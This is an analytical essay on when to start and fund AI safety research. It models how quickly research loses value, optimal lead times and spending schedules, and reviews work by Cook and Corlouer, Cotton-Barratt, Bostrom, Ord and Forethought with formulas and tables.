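| How fast extra time pays off | δ = 0.03 (half-life 23 years) | δ = 0.125 (half-life 5.5 years) | δ = 0.7 (half-life 1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1: half the benefit in 6.9 years | 14.7 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| k = 0.5: half the benefit in 1.4 years | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
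| k = 2: half the benefit in 4 months | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Upper limit, 1/δ | 33 | 8 | 1.4 |

The last row follows from the formula, because ln(1 + k/δ) is always smaller than k/δ. Starting a piece of work more than 1/δ years ahead is too early, however slowly it matures. For something that loses half its value every year, the limit is 17 months. Work that grows in value, such as recruitment in its early years, has a negative δ and no best lead time, so the earlier it starts the better.

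Even when started at the best time, work that ages quickly falls well short of its potential. With k = 0.5, a technique delivers at most 79% of its potential at δ = 0.03, 53% at δ = 0.125 and 20% at δ = 0.7. At δ = 0.125, slower work with k = 0.1 delivers at most 21%.

The rough historical rate of 9% a year gives a best lead time of 3.8 years at k = 0.5. That value of k may be too optimistic, because preference learning took 4.5 years to get from its first paper to InstructGPT. If a typical technique needed that long to reach half its potential, k would be about 0.15 and the best lead time about 6.5 years.

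Starting somewhat too early loses less value than starting too late. At k = 0.5 and δ = 0.125, a team that starts two years before the best moment loses about 10% of the maximum value, while one that starts two years after it loses 27%. Value rises steeply with lead time at first, because a technique with no time to mature is worth almost nothing, and then falls gently. A team that is unsure of its k and δ should therefore lean towards the earlier date.

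Faster AI progress shortens the best lead time by an amount that depends on what speeds up. If methods change twice as fast and safety work matures no faster, δ rises from 0.125 to 0.25 and the best lead time falls from 3.2 years to 2.2. The technique also ends up less valuable, because it ages faster but matures at the same rate. If AI also doubles the speed at which the work matures, both constants double, the best lead time falls to 1.6 years, half the original, and the technique ends up just as valuable as before.

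### From paradigm shifts to a depreciation rate

A smooth yearly loss seems a poor description of techniques that work until a new method arrives and then suddenly don't. But averaging over many possible futures turns sudden losses into a smooth one. Let changes of method arrive at random, μ of them a year on average, and let each leave a share q of the technique's value. The number of changes in s years, N, then follows a Poisson distribution with mean μs, and the average surviving share is

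E[q^N] = Σ e^(−μs) · (μs)ⁿ/n! · qⁿ = e^(−μs) · e^(μsq) = e^(−μ(1 − q)s).

This has the same form as steady depreciation, with

δ = μ(1 − q).

If a change every four years halves the technique's value, the average annual loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, the middle column of the table above. The average is the same if a change every year removes an eighth of the value, or if a change every eight years destroys all of it. But these cases call for different responses. A team can repair a technique that loses an eighth of its value each year. The only protection against a rare total loss is a second technique that relies on something else.

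The surviving share also varies widely around its average. With one change every four years on average, the average surviving share after twelve years is 22%, but exactly three changes, the expected number, would leave only 12.5%. More than a fifth of the average comes from the 5% chance that no change happens and the technique keeps its full value. If the changes came exactly every four years, the depreciation rate would be ln 2 / 4, or 0.17.

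The formula also limits how much of the historical loss can be attributed to paradigm shifts. On the narrow definition, there has been one shift in the fourteen years since 2012. Even if it had destroyed all the value of earlier work, δ would be only 1/14, or about 7% a year, below the rough historical 9%. Some of the loss must therefore have come from smaller changes of method, or from research that never worked well enough to use. On the loosest count, one change every 2.8 years, the historical rate would mean that each change left about three-quarters of the value.

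### A model of when to spend

A funder has a harder problem than a single team, because money it does not spend this year earns interest and can pay for research later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) model this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI of roughly human ability in all areas. They treat everyone who funds work on AI risk as one funder with one pot of money, and look for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of a good outcome.

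The pot M grows with interest at the rate r and shrinks with spending on research (x) and on influence over AI developers (y):

dM/dt = rM − x − y.

The stock of research R grows with spending and loses value with age. With their default settings,

dR/dt = x^0.3 − δR.

The exponent makes returns diminish steeply, since doubling the research budget produces only 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much new research. Influence, I, follows a similar equation, but it becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it and has a half-life of only 2.8 years. The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness,

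S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where γ is the weight on research and ρ determines how well one can replace the other. Preparedness then sets the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps little when the funder is far from ready, a great deal in the middle, and little again when it is almost fully prepared. Finally, the model averages the chance of success over the possible dates of AGI's arrival, weighting each date by its probability and discounting it by 2% a year for the risk of other disasters.

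The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. The article gives slightly different figures for the hard cases in different places, so the table lists those as ranges.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
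| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should be spending at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%.

The bottom row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, the funder has no time to save and may as well spend. If AGI is far off, spending on the same problem does little until the funder can afford enough to reach the steep part of the curve, so it is better to build up capital first.

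*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an earlier, simpler model that recommends much slower spending. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend, and research never loses value. Spending peaks at 3% a year if the median arrival date for AI is 2050, and reaches only 5% if the median is a decade away. The difference seems to arise mainly because the simpler model values money left over after a safe arrival, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success and has no reason to keep any. An early draft of the simpler model also ignored leftover money, and it recommended spending far more, sometimes everything at once. The best spending rate therefore depends partly on whether the funder has other worthwhile uses for the money.

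Cook says he spent at least five minutes estimating each input, "sometimes no more". At least one estimate soon went out of date, because more than half of the $32.3 billion that he attributed to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article appeared. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success by 31%.

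### The guess behind the 3% rate

To estimate how fast research depreciates, Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of current research on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. The yearly depreciation rate is the negative natural logarithm of the surviving share, divided by the number of years. They divided by 38, but there are only 28 years between 2022 and 2050. They also gave the same rate, 0.12, for both ends of the range, though 30% over 38 years gives 0.03.

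| Share still useful in 2050 | Rate over 38 years | Rate over 28 years | Best lead time at the 28-year rate, if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 5.1 years |

They adopted a rate of 0.03, which would leave 43% of the research still useful after 28 years, more than the top of their guess. This could be defended because their guess was about research on language models, while the stock of research in the model also includes skilled people and work on other subjects, which may last longer. But they do not give that reason, and using the wrong number of years with the optimistic end of their guess produces 0.03.

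Their 90% interval for the rate runs from 0.01 to 0.2 per year, which corresponds to half-lives of 69 and 3.5 years. In the small model with k = 0.5, the best lead time is 7.9 years at the lowest rate and 2.5 years at the highest. The rough historical rate of 0.09 falls inside the interval but is three times the value they used.

None of the published results shows how the spending advice changes across that interval. Cook and Corlouer varied the discount rate, the growth of capital, the starting money, the returns to spending, the amount of warning and how well influence can replace research. They also varied how serial or parallel research is, and found that the best rate of spending was faster at both extremes than in the middle, though they could not fully explain this for serial research. They never varied the depreciation of research by itself. In a later simulation, Cook drew nearly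 all the inputs at random and found that the best constant rate of spending was 4% to 6% a year. That simulation used few samples and did not separate the effect of depreciation from the effects of the other inputs.

It is unclear whether faster ageing favours spending earlier or later. It seems to favour saving money and doing the research later, but when influence ages quickly and research cannot replace it, spending heavily now is sometimes the best plan in the model. This is probably because a funder cannot store influence for a distant date, so it does best to concentrate on the possibility that AGI comes soon. Research that ages quickly might favour early spending for the same reason.

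A second model in the same article gives the clearest sign that the depreciation rate matters. It separates building capacity, such as training people and earning trust, from direct work that is useful immediately, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current systems. Direct work depreciates at a rate of 0.5, a half-life of 1.4 years, which is nearly 17 times the rate for research in the main model. For median dates of 2040 and 2050, the best schedule puts no more than about 3% of capacity a year into direct work at first. For 2030, it puts in 5% to 10%. The two models also differ in other ways, so depreciation does not explain the whole difference between their results.

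A steady programme of research is less sensitive to timing than a single project, because it keeps replacing what it loses. If a team adds one year's worth of research every year and the stock loses value at the rate δ, the amount left after t years is

R = (1 − e^(−δt)) / δ.

After twelve years of steady work, 10.1 years' worth is still useful at δ = 0.03, 6.2 at 0.125 and 1.4 at 0.7. At 0.7, almost everything a team did more than a few years before the deadline would be obsolete, so a programme that started three years ahead would be nearly as well prepared as one that started twelve years ahead.

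### When nobody knows the date

So far the date has been certain in the small model. Uncertainty raises the average surviving share of work done now. If people will need a technique in either 2 or 20 years, with equal odds, and δ is 0.125, then the average share left is

(e^(−0.25) + e^(−2.5)) / 2 = (78% + 8%) / 2 = 43%.

If they will certainly need it in 11 years, the average of 2 and 20, the share left is e^(−1.375), or 25%. Exponential decay is steep at first and then flattens, so a date earlier than the average raises the expected share left more than an equally distant later date lowers it. Using the middle of a forecast therefore understates the value of early work, and the error grows as the forecast widens.

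That alone is not an argument for starting now, because a technique needed in two years has little time to mature. Suppose a team can do the work only once, with k = 0.5. If it starts now, it delivers 49% of the technique's potential at the early date and 8% at the late one, an average of 29%. If it waits until 3.2 years before the late date, it delivers nothing at the early date and 53% at the late one, an average of 27%. The two choices are almost equal, and starting now is better as long as the early date has at least a 48% chance.

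Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives a reason to accept much worse odds. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should grow roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so one more unit of effort is worth 1 divided by the total, which will be larger if AI comes late. He compared work for "AI soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work for "AI later", in the following 50 years:

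value of soon / value of later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later effort / soon effort).

Relevance allows for the fact that people can see better what will be useful for a nearer date. Researchers at the institute guessed each ratio, and the medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

They thought AI soon was less than a quarter as likely as AI later, but extra work on AI soon was still about three times as valuable. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work in future, used the ratio of past effort instead of total effort, with a median guess of 3. This gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on AI later was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on AI soon. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results.

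Most of these ratios are based on five people's guesses, made without discussion. The guesses for relative effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone could put the first result anywhere from 0.5 to 10. The ratio of probabilities has also changed a lot since then. With Ord's median of 2038, the "soon" period, which ends in 2035, is about as likely as the later one. If the odds are even and the other guesses are unchanged, the first model would favour early dates by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1.

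The same idea changes the decision for the team that can work only once. If ten times as much other work will exist by the late date, the team's work for that date is worth a tenth as much. Starting now is then better even if the early date has only about an 8% chance.

Cotton-Barratt also saw that people might still neglect early dates, because it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look wasted afterwards. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the same feeling now discourages slow projects, because people imagine regretting years of work if AI makes it obsolete. In both cases, a choice can turn out badly even if it was right given what people knew at the time.

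Better forecasts help less than one might expect. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the spending model to compare forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039, a gap close to the one between the AI Futures Project and Ord today. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong forecast could improve its discounted chance of success by 20% to 40% by switching to the right one and adjusting its spending. Changing its credence by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. A funder who already takes both forecasts seriously therefore gains little from refining the odds it gives each, though these figures depend on the same quick guesses as the original model.

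### Work that speeds up once the system exists

In the small model, a year of research is equally productive whenever it happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects productivity to jump once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) divides the future into a phase before such a system exists and several phases after it exists but before its developers release it.

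| Phase | Length | Yearly reduction in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: first tests on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: the easier problems run out | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: slow fundamental research | No limit | 2% |

These rates are assumptions. In phases 2a and 2b, researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Together, the two phases leave 0.3^0.3 × 0.75 = 52% of the original risk, so 1.3 years with the system removes 48% of it, compared with 40% for ten years of phase 1 work at 5% a year.

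The best policy is usually to pause once the system exists, make the fast gains and then release it. With ten years of phase 1 at 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk was 20%, and 1.3 years if it was 50%. When Bostrom also lets people choose how long phase 1 lasts, skipping it to reach the fast phases sooner is best in many cases.

The length of these pauses depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept a longer wait to reduce the risk, and Bostrom leaves that case for later work. The argument about when research is productive does not depend on whose interests count.

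In Bostrom's model, progress from phase 1 never loses value. If it lost value at 12.5% a year, ten years of steady work would leave 5.7 years' worth of progress and remove only 25% of the risk instead of 40%. Depreciation therefore makes the fast phases even more important relative to earlier work.

Cook and Corlouer were much less hopeful about a similar period. They imagined that a leading company has built AGI and is holding it back for safety reasons, and guessed that a less careful rival would catch up in about half a year. They expected that doubling the budget would increase research output in that time by only 3.5%, because few people would have access to the system, but that doubling the stock of earlier research would increase it by 23%.

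These views are compatible if progress in those months is fast but limited by people, access and tools rather than money. Preparation would then be most valuable if it helped researchers use those months well, for example by giving them tests they can run on an unfamiliar system, secure places to run it, and colleagues who already know how to work together. A detailed fix for the weaknesses of an earlier system would be much less useful.

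Two papers from October 2026 examine timing within the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly becomes more capable. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge gained early protects more of the period but loses more of its value before the most powerful models arrive. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge would have lost value. In one test, tripling the productivity of research over the takeoff did not change the best time to pause development. The jump in productivity that Bostrom describes is therefore not enough by itself to justify delay.

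The other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), leaves fading out of its main calculation and includes it only when exploring uncertainty. This is common in the literature, as the table shows.

| Model | What loses value with age | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* | Nothing | 0 |
| Cook and Corlouer, main model | Research | 0.03 |
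| Cook and Corlouer, second model | Direct work | 0.5 |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | Nothing | 0 |
| *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, main calculation | Nothing | 0 |

None of these rates comes from data. A rate of zero may be reasonable for a takeoff that lasts months, but over ten or twenty years it makes early research look better than it is.

### Dividing effort between early and late dates

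A whole field can prepare for more than one date, and Ord's essay for Forethought uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show why it should. The forecast gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Under that forecast, planning only for the likeliest term would have carried a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

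Ord wants governments and universities to give early dates for AGI more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AGI came early. He worries that people already working on AI safety may have gone too far and be betting on an early date. He argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a slow project may still be the best choice even if the risk of finishing too late halves its expected value, provided it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. He thinks individuals can specialise in the dates that suit their skills, as long as somebody covers each plausible period.

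Cotton-Barratt's logarithm makes it possible to put numbers on such a division. Imagine a field with 100 person-years to spend now, a 20% chance that people will need the results soon and an 80% chance that they will need them late. If nobody else ever worked on either case, the best split would match the odds, with 20 person-years for the early date and 80 for the late one. But future researchers can still help with the late date. If they will add 300 person-years to it, and each person-year spent on it today will be worth g by the time it arrives, the field should choose the early share x that maximises

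0.2 · ln(x) + 0.8 · ln(300 + g(100 − x)),

which gives

x = 20 + 60/g,

up to the maximum of 100.

| Value of today's work by the late date (g) | Example | Effort for the early date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Research that loses 12.5% a year for 11 years | 100% |
| 1 | Work that keeps its value | 80% |
| 3 | Training people who train others | 40% |
| 10 | A very successful new field or organisation | 26% |

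The same odds can justify opposite choices, depending on how research ages. Research that ages quickly should go entirely to the early date, even though that date has only a 20% chance, because later researchers can do the late work better. Research that grows in value should go mostly to the late date. These figures are illustrative and assume that future researchers will add 300 person-years of work. If they added only 100, a field whose work kept its value would put 40% of its effort into the early date instead of 80%.

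Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a similar division by a different route. The note, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares three years by which AI might fully automate its own research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It sets aside how likely each is and considers only how much good a person or funder could do if it happened. For someone trying to prevent AI from taking over, that is

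impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The second factor accounts for ways the future could still go badly without an AI takeover, such as a handful of people seizing all power. The two researchers each estimated it by multiplying the chances of avoiding several such failures.

| Full automation of AI research by | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
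|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both rate the 2035 case highest. They think a very fast transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. On MacAskill's figures, lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. On Taylor's figures, the equivalent reduction in the 2027 case is about 1.3 points.

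Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet that condition, so they should aim at the shorter dates. Funders should aim nearer to 2035. With little time left, skilled people are in short supply but money is not, and new projects cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A later date leaves time to build organisations, and perhaps to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively aim at 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

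The growth of resources supports the advice to funders. The note estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and 6. With those figures for g in the calculation above, a funder would put between 48% and 30% of its effort into the early date, compared with 100% for a researcher whose work ages at 12.5% a year. Growth that fast may not continue, because much of it came from a few very rich donors.

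The estimates of the value of the future are much weaker evidence. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that the nearest date might have ranked highest if they had made the estimates on another day. Their estimates differ by a factor of three to five in every row, though only the ratios between rows affect the advice. The note also does not calculate how research becomes outdated. Including this would strengthen its advice to researchers to work on nearer dates.

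As of December 2026, the earliest of the three dates is about a year away. In the small model, a project would reach less than 10% of its potential in that year if it matures at k = 0.1, 39% at k = 0.5, and 86% at k = 2. Researchers who follow the advice to aim at 2027 therefore need projects that produce useful results within months, such as running existing tests on new models or putting a known safeguard into use.
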